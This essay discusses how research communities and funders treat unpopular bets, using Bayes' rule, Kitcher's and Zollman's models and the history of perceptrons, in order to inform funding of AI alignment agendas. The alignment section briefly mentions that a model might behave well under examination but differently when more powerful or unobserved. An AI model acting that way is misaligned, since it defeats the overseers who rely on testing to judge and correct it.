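# How Research Communities Treat Unpopular Bets That Prove Right, and What That Means for Funding AI Alignment

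## What a contrarian research bet is and why hindsight misleads

A contrarian research bet is sustained work on a technical idea that most experts in the field think is unlikely to succeed. A few such bets have transformed sciences, and many more have come to nothing. The Australian geologist Warren Carey made one of each. In the early 1950s he taught that continents move, an idea most geologists then rejected but nearly all now accept. In 1956 he claimed, wrongly, that the Earth is expanding, and he defended the idea for four decades. How could a funder at the time have told the two ideas apart?

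When Carey submitted a paper on bent mountain belts in 1954, the journal sent it to three professors of geology, all avowed opponents of continental drift. Le Grand recounts in *Carey, Samuel Warren* that their comments were hostile and disparaging. A friendlier journal printed the paper a year later, and supporters of drift soon cited it widely. Carey's idea that the Earth is expanding came out of the same line of work. When he fitted South America and Africa together on a specially made globe, small gaps remained, but they vanished if he assumed a smaller Earth.

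Both theories also faced a similar main objection, that their proponents could not explain the cause. Alfred Wegener, who proposed drift in 1912, had no plausible account of what moved the continents, as Quartz notes in a list of twenty rejected ideas that proved correct. Carey admitted in 1976 that he knew no cause for the expansion. A careful funder might have noticed that both theories had candidate mechanisms by the 1950s, since drift had slow convection in the mantle and expansion had one of a sort in the physicist Paul Dirac's speculation that gravity weakens over time. Precise measurements came far too late to help funders choose between them. NASA (2011) put the average change in the Earth's radius at about 0.1 millimetres a year, which is statistically insignificant.

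### Unpopular, novel, neglected, rejected

Many contrarian bets belong to an *agenda*, a research direction that one or more groups pursue over years, with its own theory of how it would solve a problem. *Credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim, such as the claim that an agenda can work. Most experts have low credence in a contrarian bet. The person making it may be nearly certain it will work, or may think success is unlikely but valuable enough to justify trying.

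A bet is *underfunded* if it gets less money than the evidence available at the time justified, whatever happened later. The outcome alone therefore doesn't prove whether funders were right to back or reject it.

A *signal* is something observable before the outcome that is more common among bets that prove right than among those that prove wrong. Carey's record suggests that defiance of authority is a poor signal, though one career can't settle the matter. His motto, which Quilty and Banks quote in *Samuel Warren Carey 1911-2002*, was "disbelieve if you can", and he lived by it both when he was right and when he was wrong. Franzoni and Veugelers (2025) point out in *Funding Breakthrough Research* that people can identify a breakthrough only by its outcome. Some features, such as riskiness and novelty, raise the odds, but none is necessary or sufficient.

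Complaints that science ignores its rebels often conflate several different situations. An idea is unpopular if most experts would give it low credence when asked, as they would have given neural networks during long stretches of the last century. An unpopular idea need not be new. Continental drift was still deeply unpopular in 1950, nearly forty years after it was proposed.

The studies that Franzoni and Veugelers review measure novelty by features such as whether a paper is the first to cite a particular pair of journals together. Many novel papers provoke no objection. They are still riskier than ordinary papers, because they are more likely to be among the most cited and also more likely to get few citations or none.

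Unpopular work can also be neglected. Allan Cormack published two papers in 1963 and 1964 that laid mathematical groundwork for the CT scanner. They appeared in a well-known physics journal and nobody attacked them, but they drew only seven citations in the following decade. Campanario (2009), in *Rejecting and resisting Nobel class discoveries*, thinks such neglect is worse than hostility, which at least attracts attention.

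Other ideas are rejected after being examined. *Physical Review Letters* turned down Robert Laughlin's first theory of the fractional quantum Hall effect, an odd behaviour of electrons in strong magnetic fields, because a referee found mistakes in it. Cold fusion is another example, since laboratories tried it. A funder learns a good deal about an idea from hearing that a competent referee found an error in it, but almost nothing from hearing that nobody has read the paper.

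*Best Case Contrarians*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, starts from the claim that, across many topics, accuracy is highest at the median opinion and falls towards the extremes, so a contrarian needs some unusual feature that marks an exception. An earlier post there, *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*, gives a reason to put somewhat less weight on unpopularity. Researchers who want credit do better to avoid an odd idea now and adopt it once it becomes respectable, so a lack of supporters partly reflects career incentives. The argument is plausible, though the evidence offered for it is a handful of careers, including the blogger's own. It applies much more to which ideas experts will work on than to how likely they privately think those ideas are.

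### Four cells, one of them famous

Sort research bets by whether they got money and whether they proved right, and there are four cells.

| | Proved right | Proved wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Got money** | Carey's moving continents, on a professor's salary | Carey's expanding Earth, on the same salary |
| **Refused money** | Mario Capecchi's gene targeting, at its first application | Declined applications that nobody has a reason to reread |

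Capecchi's story shows why writers are so drawn to the lower left cell. In 1980 he asked the US National Institutes of Health for money to test whether new DNA could be directed to a chosen gene in a mammalian cell. The reviewers rejected the proposal because they thought the chance of the DNA finding its match was vanishingly small. By 1984 he had good evidence that it could. He resubmitted to the same committee, whose critique, as quoted by Campanario, began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." He shared the Nobel Prize in 2007.

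Popular histories take nearly all their cases from unpopular bets that proved right. Matt Kaplan's *I Told You So!* (2026), for example, is subtitled "Scientists Who Were Ridiculed, Exiled, and Imprisoned for Being Right". Campanario's collection is similarly selective. It covers 19 future laureates who met resistance from colleagues and 24 who met it from editors or referees, and all of them won in the end. He acknowledges that the sample is unsystematic. Quartz does warn its readers that rejected ideas turn out wrong far more often than right.

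Stories of vindicated mavericks aren't always reliable either. *Learning to love scientific consensus*, a blog post, checked the first ten names on a viral list of them and judged that about a third fitted the legend. The physicist Hannes Alfvén fitted it, having been ignored for thirty years. Robert Bakker, famous for arguing that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, didn't, because he had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. The fraction is rough because the post relied on short online biographies, but it suggests that some supposedly lone geniuses weren't alone in their ideas.

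Survivorship bias is the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that lasted long enough to be visible. Farnam Street retells Cicero's story of the sceptic Diagoras, who was shown pictures of people whose prayers had saved them at sea and asked where the pictures were of those who drowned. Abandoned research projects are similarly hard to find. Dahl (2026), commenting on a comparison between human and machine-generated research ideas, notes that people mention projects in lab meetings, try them briefly and drop them, or lose them when a funder refuses, and no published paper records the loss. Some kinds of idea disappear more often than others, so the kinds that survive least often will look rarer than they were.

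The bias also hides some winners. In Scientific American's *The Empty Half of the Glass May Also Be Full*, the astronomer Avi Loeb argues that for every dismissed idea that narrowly survived, there must have been others whose value nobody recognised. He is probably right that some exist, but nobody can count them, and his argument goes no further than "must have been many".

Knowing about the bias doesn't protect people much. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021) showed participants founders of five billion-dollar startups, then asked them to bet on whether a new company was more likely to reach that size if its founder was a college graduate or a dropout. Each of the five startups had at least one founder of each kind, so the experimenters could show one group only graduates and another only dropouts from the same companies. Participants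 had to acknowledge that the examples were one-sided, and a correct bet earned them a dollar. Those who had seen dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than those who had seen graduates. Many wrote causal explanations for their choice, although the experimenters had supplied none.

A reader of maverick biographies is in much the same position, except that the stories are better written and come with no warning. The biographer also chooses which trait to emphasise. Lifchits and colleagues describe a small imaginary population in which four of five selected successes share a feature, but only six of all seventeen successes have it. Across the whole population, the feature is associated with failure.

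### When a refusal was right and the idea was too

Hindsight also distorts judgements of the people who said no. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to rate the quality of medical decisions and found that the same decision got higher ratings when it happened to turn out well, an effect psychologists call outcome bias. The original experiment had only 20 participants, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated it with 692 and found a large effect. The effect was still 0.64 standard deviations among participants who had said that outcomes should not count.

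Hindsight bias proper is the feeling that the result was foreseeable all along. *Hindsight devalues science* induces it in readers by presenting a set of social-science findings as real, then revealing that each is the reverse of what researchers found. One reader admitted to instantly believing most of them. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat the two biases as independent effects, so correcting one may not correct the other.

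In 1980 the committee gave a specific technical reason for its decision on Capecchi's proposal, and he had not yet shown that gene targeting worked. His later prize is irrelevant to whether the committee was wrong, which depends on what probability of success it was reasonable to assign at the time, what a feasibility test would have cost and what else the money could have bought.

*A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (2009) quotes an assessment of Canadian health grants by Thorngate, Faregh and Young, who found that when proposals are abundant and money is short, most funding errors are refusals. Many losing proposals were statistically indistinguishable from winning ones. Some of those will later prove right, and it will look as if reviewers failed to see their merit, when the refusals had more to do with the shortage of money.

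### Base rates and Bayes' rule

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of contrarian bets prove right. This share is the *base rate*. Suppose also that some signal is five times as common among the right bets as among the wrong ones. A funder who sees that signal in a bet should then raise the estimated chance that the bet is right from 2% to about 9%.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bets, 20 are right and 980 are wrong. If half of the right bets and a tenth of the wrong ones show the signal, then 108 bets show it, 10 of them right and 98 wrong. A bet that shows the signal therefore has about a 9% chance of being right.

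Bayes' rule gives the same answer without the head count. In its odds form:

odds after seeing the signal = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how common the signal is among right bets divided by how common it is among wrong ones, here 5. A 2% chance is odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Multiplying by 5 gives odds of 5 to 49, which is a chance of 5 in 54, again about 9%. This rule for updating odds follows from the definition of conditional probability. The chance that a bet is right given the signal is the share of all bets that are right and show the signal, divided by the share that show the signal. The chance that it is wrong has the same denominator, which cancels when the first chance is divided by the second. Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* works through the same steps with a medical test.

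The starting point matters as much as the signal does:

| Base rate | Signal 2 times as common | 5 times | 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 2% | 4% | 9% | 29% |
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 69% |

Two signals of strength five would raise the 2% bet's chance of being right to about 34% if the signals were independent, meaning that having one doesn't make the other more likely, either among right bets or among wrong ones. Real signals usually overlap, so the gain would be smaller.

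A bet with a 9% chance of success still pays on average if success would be worth more than about eleven times the cost. Without any information about the signal, success would have to be worth fifty times the cost.

Ten of the 892 bets without the signal turned out to be right, so each bet in that group had roughly a 1% chance. A sensible funder would have turned down all ten unless the potential payoff was enormous, yet later accounts would present them as stories of persecuted genius.

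Baruch Blumberg linked a blood protein called Australia antigen to viral hepatitis. By his own account, referees initially rejected a paper of his because it proposed another candidate virus when there were already many. Their reasoning from base rates was fair, even though Blumberg went on to share the Nobel Prize in 1976.

Nobody knows how often contrarian bets prove right, because the failures are mostly missing from the record. Lifchits and colleagues show that one can learn from successes alone, but only if the successes are a representative sample and the feature being studied is more common among them than in the whole population, neither of which is true of lists of mavericks.

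### Why the question presses on AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, even as the systems become more capable than the people checking them. Some researchers try to read the computations inside a neural network. Others study how weaker overseers could supervise stronger systems, or look for a mathematical theory of goal-directed agents. Experts disagree about which of these agendas could work at all, and one respected group may dismiss an approach that another considers essential. There is also no agreed test of success. A model that behaves well under examination may behave differently when it has more power or detects no observer, and the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. *Learning to love scientific consensus* guesses that vindicated mavericks waited perhaps ten years on average for recognition. It also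 cites worry about advanced AI, which went from fringe to mostly respectable in about ten years, as a sign of science working well. Alignment funders must choose among agendas while the systems keep improving, and they may not have ten years to find out which agendas deserved the money.

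## Models of how many researchers should work on an unpopular idea

A funder who has estimated how likely each of several rival ideas is to be right still has to decide how many people should work on each. Since 1990, philosophers of science have built small mathematical models to find out when backing only the most likely idea is a bad policy.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) opens *The Division of Cognitive Labor* with a fable about chemistry. In the 1770s almost every chemist in Europe believed that burning matter gives off a substance called phlogiston. By 1804 Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry had replaced that theory. Kitcher imagines that just before noon on 23 April 1787 the evidence favoured phlogiston by 0.51 to 0.49, and that an experiment of Lavoisier's at noon reversed the two figures. If every chemist always worked on the better-supported theory, the whole profession would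 switch to Lavoisier's almost at once. Each chemist would have weighed the evidence correctly, but anyone responsible for chemistry as a whole would want some of them to keep working on phlogiston, since the next experiment might reverse the figures again.

Researchers can work on a less likely theory without believing it. Kitcher points out that a lone inquirer who only wants to hold true beliefs has no reason to spend years on a theory that is probably false. She does have a reason if her colleagues are already working on the likelier theory. His example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when geophysicists seemed to have proved that the necessary forces were impossibly large. Kitcher thinks geology was better off with a few people like du Toit, even if their opponents had the better arguments at the time.

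The fable is an easy case because the two theories are almost level. Kitcher also works out, with heavy simplifications, how far apart they can be before everyone should join the favourite. Let q1 and q2 be the credences in the two theories, which add up to 1. If everyone works on one theory, the community gains u1 if it is true and loses u1 if it is false. If the community divides and settles the dispute, it gains a smaller amount, u2. Let p be the chance that a true theory overcomes its current problems when enough people work on it. Dividing is better when

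p × u2 > (q1 − q2) × u1

With credences of 0.51 and 0.49, the right-hand side is only 2% of u1, so dividing is better for almost any values of the other numbers. With credences of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 80% of u1, so dividing makes sense only if it is very likely to show which theory is true and is worth nearly as much as having backed the true theory from the start.

### Dividing a hundred researchers

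Kitcher gets a more useful answer for rival methods than for rival theories. In another of his stories, chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule can either use X-ray crystallography or guess and build tinker-toy models. Everyone agrees that crystallography gives each chemist the better chance of success, so everyone chooses it, and the problem remains unsolved.

The chemists compared the methods' overall prospects when they should have compared *marginal returns*, the extra chance of success that one more researcher or dollar adds. That extra chance can be tiny when many researchers already work on a method.

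Suppose two agendas, in AI alignment or any other field, share 100 researchers, and at most one of the two can work. Credence is 0.5 in the favourite and 0.1 in the other, leaving 0.4 for neither working. Assume also that n researchers solve a workable agenda with probability 1 − exp(−n/k), where k describes how many people an agenda can usefully absorb. The chance of solving it is then 63% with k people, 86% with 2k and 95% with 3k.

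If n1 people work on the favourite and n2 on the other, the total chance of success is

0.5 × (1 − exp(−n1/k)) + 0.1 × (1 − exp(−n2/k))

One more person on the favourite adds about (0.5/k) × exp(−n1/k), and one more on the other agenda adds about (0.1/k) × exp(−n2/k). If one of these figures were larger, moving somebody across would raise the total. At the best split they are therefore equal, unless one agenda has already taken everybody. Cancelling k and taking logarithms gives

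n1 − n2 = k × ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 1.61k

Kitcher uses the same formula, except that his k is the inverse of this one. For k = 30, the favourite should get about 48 more people than the other agenda, so the best split of 100 is 74 to 26. The favourite then contributes about 46 percentage points to the chance of success and the other agenda about 6, for a total of 52%, compared with 48% if everyone works on the favourite.

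| k | Best split | Success with everyone on the favourite | Success at the best split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 to 42 | 50% | 60% |
| 30 | 74 to 26 | 48% | 52% |
| 60 | 98 to 2 | 41% | 41% |
| 100 | 100 to 0 | 32% | 32% |

Every row uses the same credences, but the benefit of adding people to the favourite falls at different rates. When k is 30, the hundredth person on the favourite adds only 0.06 percentage points to the chance of success, while the first person on the other agenda adds 0.33, even though that agenda is one-fifth as likely to work. When k is 100, moving anyone from the favourite to the other agenda would lower the chance of success.

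Saturation matters at least as much as credence. Starting from the 74 to 26 split, halving the credence in the unlikely agenda to 0.05 reduces its share from 26 people to 15, while doubling k instead reduces it to 2.

An unlikely agenda should get at least one researcher if the credence in it is above a certain threshold. That threshold is the credence in the favourite multiplied by the chance that the favourite, if workable, would still be unsolved with everybody working on it. The threshold is just under 2% for k = 30 and about 18% for k = 100, so a funder who turns down an idea with a 10% chance might be making a mistake in a field where k is 30 but doing the right thing in one where k is 100.

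The exact split matters less than the formula might suggest. For k = 30, putting anywhere from 10 to 40 people on the unlikely agenda keeps the total above 50%. This wide range helps because nobody knows these credences to two decimal places. It also means the gain from dividing people well is modest, at least in this example.

The shape of the curve is a bigger worry. The exponential formula makes the first researcher on an agenda the most productive, and Kitcher doubts that this is always realistic. He also tries an S-shaped curve, where an agenda makes little progress until it has a critical mass of people, then speeds up, then levels off. If an agenda needs 40 people to reach its full potential, 20 people get half of it on his curve, but 4 people get less than 3%. With 100 researchers, two agendas of that size could both reach their full potential, so the community should still divide,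 but token grants for the unpopular one would be close to useless.

### Whether ambition spreads researchers out

No one assigns scientists to agendas in this way, but Kitcher suggests that vanity might partly produce a good split. Suppose whoever solves the problem wins a prize, and everyone working on the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. A scientist may then do better by leaving a crowded favourite for a method with fewer competitors. Kitcher shows that under some conditions selfish scientists end up close to the best split, while high-minded scientists who each follow the evidence all choose the favourite.

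In the worked example, the outcome depends heavily on those conditions. With k = 10, selfish researchers would settle with 88 on the favourite and 12 on the alternative. That gives a 57% chance of success, most of the way from 50% to the best possible 60%. With k = 30, nobody would leave the favourite, because a researcher who switched alone would have a 0.33% chance of the prize, compared with 0.48% for staying. The community would still gain if 26 people switched.

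Kitcher finds a similar problem with his S-shaped curve, since one researcher switching to the neglected method can't supply a critical mass. He argues that local autocracy can make a community more flexible, because a laboratory director who changes direction takes a whole group of graduate students along, and several people moving at once may be enough to make the method worth joining.

*The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (Strevens 2003) applies this kind of reasoning to a real custom, the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first and none to the runner-up, however close. A second discovery of the same thing adds little for society, so Strevens argues that rewarding only the first sends researchers roughly where they do the most good. A promising programme attracts researchers until each one's chance of getting the credit is too small, and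 then some of them move to other programmes.

In *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, Rubin and Schneider consider 100 scientists divided between two programmes, which this time could both succeed. With n people, the stronger programme succeeds with probability n/(n + 10) and the weaker with probability n/(n + 50). The chance that at least one succeeds is highest, at about 92%, when 70 people work on the stronger programme and 30 on the weaker. If everyone works on the stronger one, it is 91%. Dividing the scientists can therefore help even when the programmes are not mutually exclusive, though the gain is again small.

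Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, object that Kitcher and Strevens assume every scientist knows how many people are working on each project and exactly how each project's chance of success depends on that number. Both assumptions are rarely true. Muldoon and Weisberg simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one, then limited how many colleagues each could see. With full information, most chose the harder project, which was the right split for a community that size. As the scientists saw fewer colleagues, more of them chose the easier project, because each saw few people working on it and concluded that it needed help. When they could see only their near neighbours, none worked on the harder project.

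That simulation is somewhat unfair, because its scientists act as if colleagues they can't see don't exist. Real scientists would presumably guess that the rest of their field looks like the part they know. Muldoon and Weisberg reply that the colleagues a scientist knows are a biased sample, since labs cluster around similar problems, and that hardly any scientists know the size of their field. This reply is persuasive for a large discipline but less so for a specialty small enough to meet in one room, and Muldoon and Weisberg accept that some such fields come close to Kitcher's assumption.

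Disagreement about the projects themselves did less damage. When the simulated scientists held varying opinions about how hard the projects were, between 1% and 12% of them chose the wrong project, usually the easier one. In a community of only 50, about 17% wrongly chose the harder one instead. Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a project has an objective chance of success that everyone could know. Phlogiston chemistry was never going to work, so a figure such as 0.25 can only describe how much a community is willing to bet. The allocation formula still works, since it uses credences anyway, but scientists are unlikely to all use the same ones.

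The credit argument has other weak points. Romero (2017) argues in *Novelty vs. Replicability* that it assumes first findings hold up, even though rewarding only the first discoverer discourages others from checking them. In *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013), Strevens himself considers several ways the rule can fail and leave one programme with far more researchers than it should have.

### When the credit goes to latecomers

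People who take up a neglected idea often don't get the credit when it succeeds, though all these arguments for ambition assume they will. In 1935 Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof that no deterministic theory could underlie quantum mechanics, but almost nobody noticed. John Bell found the same flaw in 1964, when physicists were readier to listen, and he got the prestige. Rubin and Schneider use this story to show that credit depends on whose name reaches most of the community first, which favours the well connected. In their simulations, scientists choose programmes partly by how likely people like them are to get credit there, and a community that starts at the best split between programmes, 70 to 30, soon moves away from it.

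The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar process in *Even When Contrarians Win, They Lose*. Two people start out equal, and one takes up an unpopular idea while the other builds a conventional career. Ten or thirty years later the idea becomes respectable, and the conventional researcher moves into the field. The contrarian got there first and knows the subject better, but the newcomer has better publications and contacts, can explain the idea in terms the mainstream already uses, and lends prestige to any funder who wants to be early to a trend. Once the newcomer has won a few contests for jobs or money, those wins make later ones easier. The newcomer can also choose slightly different methods and topics, which then come to seem the important ones. Hanson says something like this happened to the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart and the physicist Hugh Everett, among others.

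Hanson's point fits easily into Kitcher's model. In the case with k = 10, where ambition worked fairly well, the best split would put 42 people on the unlikely agenda. But nobody will leave the favourite if those who join the unlikely agenda expect to keep less than about 53% of the credit when it succeeds. Ambition therefore attracts people to a neglected idea only if they trust the field to credit those who worked on it first.

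Hanson distinguishes credit from influence. Someone who wants influence can take up an odd idea early, and influence is easier to gain this way than it looks. Most people wait because they prefer credit, so a lack of supporters is weaker evidence against an idea than it seems.

Bayes' rule shows how much career incentives can weaken the evidence that a lack of supporters provides against an idea. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these incentives leave 95% of ideas that will prove right, and 99% of those that will prove wrong, with only a handful of people in their early years. Learning that an idea has only a handful of people then multiplies the odds that it is right by 95/99, which hardly changes them. If early supporters of good ideas could count on being rewarded, perhaps only 30% of the right ideas would have so few people. If the figure for wrong ideas stayed at 99%, the same observation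 would cut the odds by about 70%. Hanson also says that having few supporters would be much stronger evidence against an idea if the incentives were better.

Senior opinion may also be a biased guide. Akerlof and Michaillat (2017), in *Beetles*, model a profession in which tenured researchers slightly favour candidates who share their beliefs, and show that it may never converge on the true theory. This theoretical result doesn't show how often real disciplines fail to converge, but it gives a funder a reason to ask why an idea has so few supporters before treating its unpopularity as evidence against it.

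### How bad luck ends a search

Kitcher and Strevens take the prospects of each agenda as fixed. In practice, researchers learn about an idea's prospects by working on it, and they stop learning when they abandon it. The philosopher Kevin Zollman simulated the consequences in a 2007 paper and published a fuller version in 2010. He treated research as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces two machines with unknown payout rates and can learn about only one of them with each pull.

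In the 2010 version, each scientist estimates how often each of two methods succeeds. She keeps a tally of successes and a tally of failures for each method, and her estimate is the successes divided by the total. The tallies start at random values between 0 and 4, so first impressions differ but are weak. In every round, each scientist runs 1,000 trials of the method she currently rates higher, then adds her results and those of any colleagues she is in contact with to her tallies. Bayes' rule requires exactly this update for tallies of this kind. After 10,000 rounds, Zollman checked whether everyone had ended up on the better method.

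An example with smaller numbers shows how a community can go wrong. Suppose everyone knows that the standard method works half the time, and a new one works 60% of the time, which nobody knows yet. A scientist starts with a tally of 3 successes and 2 failures for the new method, so she estimates that it works 60% of the time. She tries it ten times and gets only four successes. Her tally is now 7 to 8 and her estimate 47%, so she goes back to the standard method. The chance of a run at least that bad is about 17%. She won't discover that it was bad luck, because she is no longer collecting data on the new method. The opposite mistake tends to correct itself, because people keep using a poor method after a lucky start and its average falls.

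If all her colleagues see her results, they may all give up on the new method together. If only two of them do, others may still be trying it, and their successes can eventually persuade her to return to it. In Zollman's simulations, scientists arranged in a ring, where each saw the results of only two neighbours, settled on the better method more often than scientists who saw everyone's results.

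Stubbornness had a similar effect, because scientists with very strong initial opinions didn't abandon a method after one bad run. But groups that were both stubborn and poorly connected did badly, and many were still divided after 10,000 rounds. Groups benefited from *transient diversity*, a period in which a community keeps testing several rival ideas before it settles on one. Zollman's historical example is the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers, which most researchers dropped after an influential 1954 study.

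This kind of diversity slows a community down. Zollman consistently found that the communities most likely to reach the right answer also took longer to reach it. A slower but more reliable community isn't obviously better when the problem is a disease that kills people every year, or anything else with a deadline.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) challenges the robustness of the finding that scientists can do better by communicating less. When a problem is easy, nearly every community solves it, however much its members communicate. Communicating less helps only when the problem is hard, which is also when good data are scarcest and withholding them wastes the most time.

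Zollman modeled a hard problem, in which two methods succeeded 50% and 49.9% of the time. By an ordinary statistical rule of thumb, telling them apart would take around two million trials of each. A community that settled on the worse one would lose one success per thousand trials. His explanation of how bad luck ends a search is still convincing, but the effect would matter much more if the abandoned method were far better and a few early failures happened to hide its advantage.

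Experiments with people have had mixed results. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, describe an experiment by Derex and Boyd in which groups of six built technologies in stages. Groups whose members all saw each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected groups were much more likely to reach them. But Mason and Watts found that poorly connected groups generally did worse at solving problems.

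Agreeing too readily can also hinder inquiry. *The Mix Matters* uses a more recent bandit model to examine what researchers should do when they learn that a colleague disagrees. It attributes the conflict between compromising on beliefs and inquiring successfully to how norms for what to believe interact with norms for how to investigate. Kitcher's distinction between believing an idea and pursuing it suggests one way to ease this conflict, since colleagues can agree on how likely each idea is to be right and still work on different ones.

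### Which remedies are practical

Wu and O'Connor review the many mechanisms that preserve diversity in these models and ask which could be used in practice. They reject limits on communication because the delays would outweigh the benefits, but make an exception for checking results. For example, the four teams that produced images from the Event Horizon Telescope worked in isolation so that no team could pass its mistakes to the others. Mild confirmation bias helps simulated communities too, since biased scientists stick with an idea for longer, but Wu and O'Connor think it would be reckless to encourage it. Stubborn people can split a field permanently, and outsiders can exploit scientific disagreement to delay action, as tobacco companies did.

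Funders are best placed to support work on unpopular ideas. An individual facing a bandit problem can do well by choosing the option that looks best most of the time and trying the others with some small probability. A scientific community could do the same by giving most of its money to the leading ideas and a smaller amount to the rest. Individual scientists have little incentive to explore, because everyone benefits from the results while only the explorer bears the risk. Wu and O'Connor suggest long-term grants to protect labs that work on unpopular ideas, and some compensation for the people who take those jobs. They also suggest a partial lottery, a random draw among proposals that have passed a quality threshold, for cases where experts disagree about which ideas are promising.

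They also recommend requiring companies to share more of their research and giving more weight to researchers whose colleagues tend to ignore them. In one of Wu's models, people whose results the majority disregards reach the truth more often than the majority, because they learn from everyone while the majority learns only from its own members.

The recommendation about funders works best where one or two bodies supply most of a field's money, or where several are willing to coordinate. In the United States, businesses pay for 72% of research and development, and a public funder has no say over most of that spending. A funder also has to know which ideas the field is neglecting and roughly how promising they are, but the experts it consults disagree about this.

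For some problems, researchers should keep testing an idea that looks worse for longer than a bandit model would imply. In a bandit problem, the only reason to keep testing such an idea is that it might turn out to be better. Wu and O'Connor describe a drug that really is worse than its rival, so doctors sensibly stop prescribing and studying it. The drug would have been very effective in combination with another therapy, but trials comparing the two drugs would never have revealed this.

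## Minority bets that proved right: neural networks, ulcer bacteria and mRNA

Neural networks, the bacterial theory of stomach ulcers and medicines made from messenger RNA were all out of favour for years, and people who stuck with each of them later won Nobel Prizes. Modellers such as Zollman have to assume why a good idea loses supporters, but for these cases there is some evidence in interviews, old journals and a few financial figures. It helps a funder to know what the majority believed and how good its reasons were, who paid for the work anyway, what evidence the minority had at the time, and what finally changed minds.

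### A learning machine and its critics

In July 1958, the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) announced at a press conference in Washington that it was supporting the perceptron, a network of simplified artificial neurons designed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. After each mistake, a training rule adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, until the network sorts its inputs correctly. In the demonstration, a simulated perceptron learned to tell whether a square was on the left or right of a field, and got 97 out of 100 right. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the machine to walk, talk and be conscious of its existence.

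The result was more modest than the coverage suggested. Olazaran (1991) explains in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* that the perceptron grouped shapes by how far they overlapped on its artificial retina, so it couldn't have distinguished squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions. Rosenblatt wrote openly about the machine's limits. His 1962 book lists fifteen unsolved problems, two of which he found baffling: separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. He also made grand claims, such as that the machine could have original ideas, and his critics remembered these better than the limits he had acknowledged.

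Most of the critics worked on symbolic AI, which tried to produce intelligence by programming explicit rules for manipulating symbols. The best known was Marvin Minsky, who had gone to high school with Rosenblatt and quarrelled with him at conferences. Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert spent years proving what the simplest perceptrons couldn't do, and published the results in 1969 as *Perceptrons*.

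One of these limits is that a perceptron with two inputs cannot learn to fire when exactly one input is on and stay off otherwise. Each input, x1 or x2, is either 0 or 1, and the output unit fires when w1x1 + w2x2 is greater than a threshold t, where w1 and w2 are the weights. Firing for the first input alone requires w1 > t, and firing for the second alone requires w2 > t. Staying off when both inputs are off requires t to be at least 0. But then w1 + w2 is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on.

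A middle layer avoids this limitation. One middle unit can detect whether at least one input is on, another can detect whether both are, and the output unit fires when only the first is active. Researchers knew in the 1960s that multilayer networks could represent much more than single-layer ones, but they didn't know how to train them. With one layer, a wrong answer shows directly which connections to adjust, and Rosenblatt had shown that adjusting them this way finds a correct setting in a finite number of steps whenever one exists. With more layers, an error at the output doesn't reveal which earlier connections caused it. Rosenblatt put this problem on his list and recognised that building a bigger machine wouldn't solve it.

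The majority's doubts about single-layer networks rested on mathematical proof. For multilayer networks, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem. Readers generally took the book to have settled the question for both kinds of network. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block protested in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider the single-layer machine typical.

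The sociologist Olazaran concludes that the criticism was no more rational than the defence. That seems too strong, since by his own account the neural network groups were having serious trouble with their machines well before the book came out. But he is right that the theorems didn't justify abandoning the whole approach.

### A book that came late

According to the usual account, *Perceptrons* ended neural network research. Minsky himself told an interviewer in 1981 that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before the book, and that the book stopped them.

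The dates don't fit this account very well. Olazaran identifies three main American groups working on neural networks. The Stanford Research Institute group gave them up when its funding ran out in 1966, and moved to a robot project within symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow's group had already turned to antennas and telephone systems, where its learning rule worked well. By 1969 only Rosenblatt was still building perceptrons, including Tobermory, a machine meant to see, hear and speak. He died in a boating accident in 1971. The book came out after most of the people it was aimed at had left the field, though Minsky still bears some responsibility because he had been making the same arguments in public since the late 1950s.

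Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that the official version, in which Minsky and Papert had shown that further progress was impossible, arose because symbolic AI researchers needed to establish their field as legitimate, with its own funding and authority. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the new winners rewrote the history. A funder who draws lessons from either version about how to judge unpopular work should bear in mind that the people telling it had a financial interest in the story.

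Concern about how research money was being spent was also one of the motives for the book. Papert later acknowledged that there was some hostility behind the research, and said it was driven partly by seeing funds and effort go into misleading attempts to apply neural networks. Minsky complained that the perceptron researchers wanted money for bigger machines although they didn't seem to be getting anywhere.

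### The Navy's money and ARPA's money

Most US federal support for AI came from defence agencies, above all the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). ARPA backed symbolic AI, while Rosenblatt's funding came mainly, and perhaps entirely, from the ONR.

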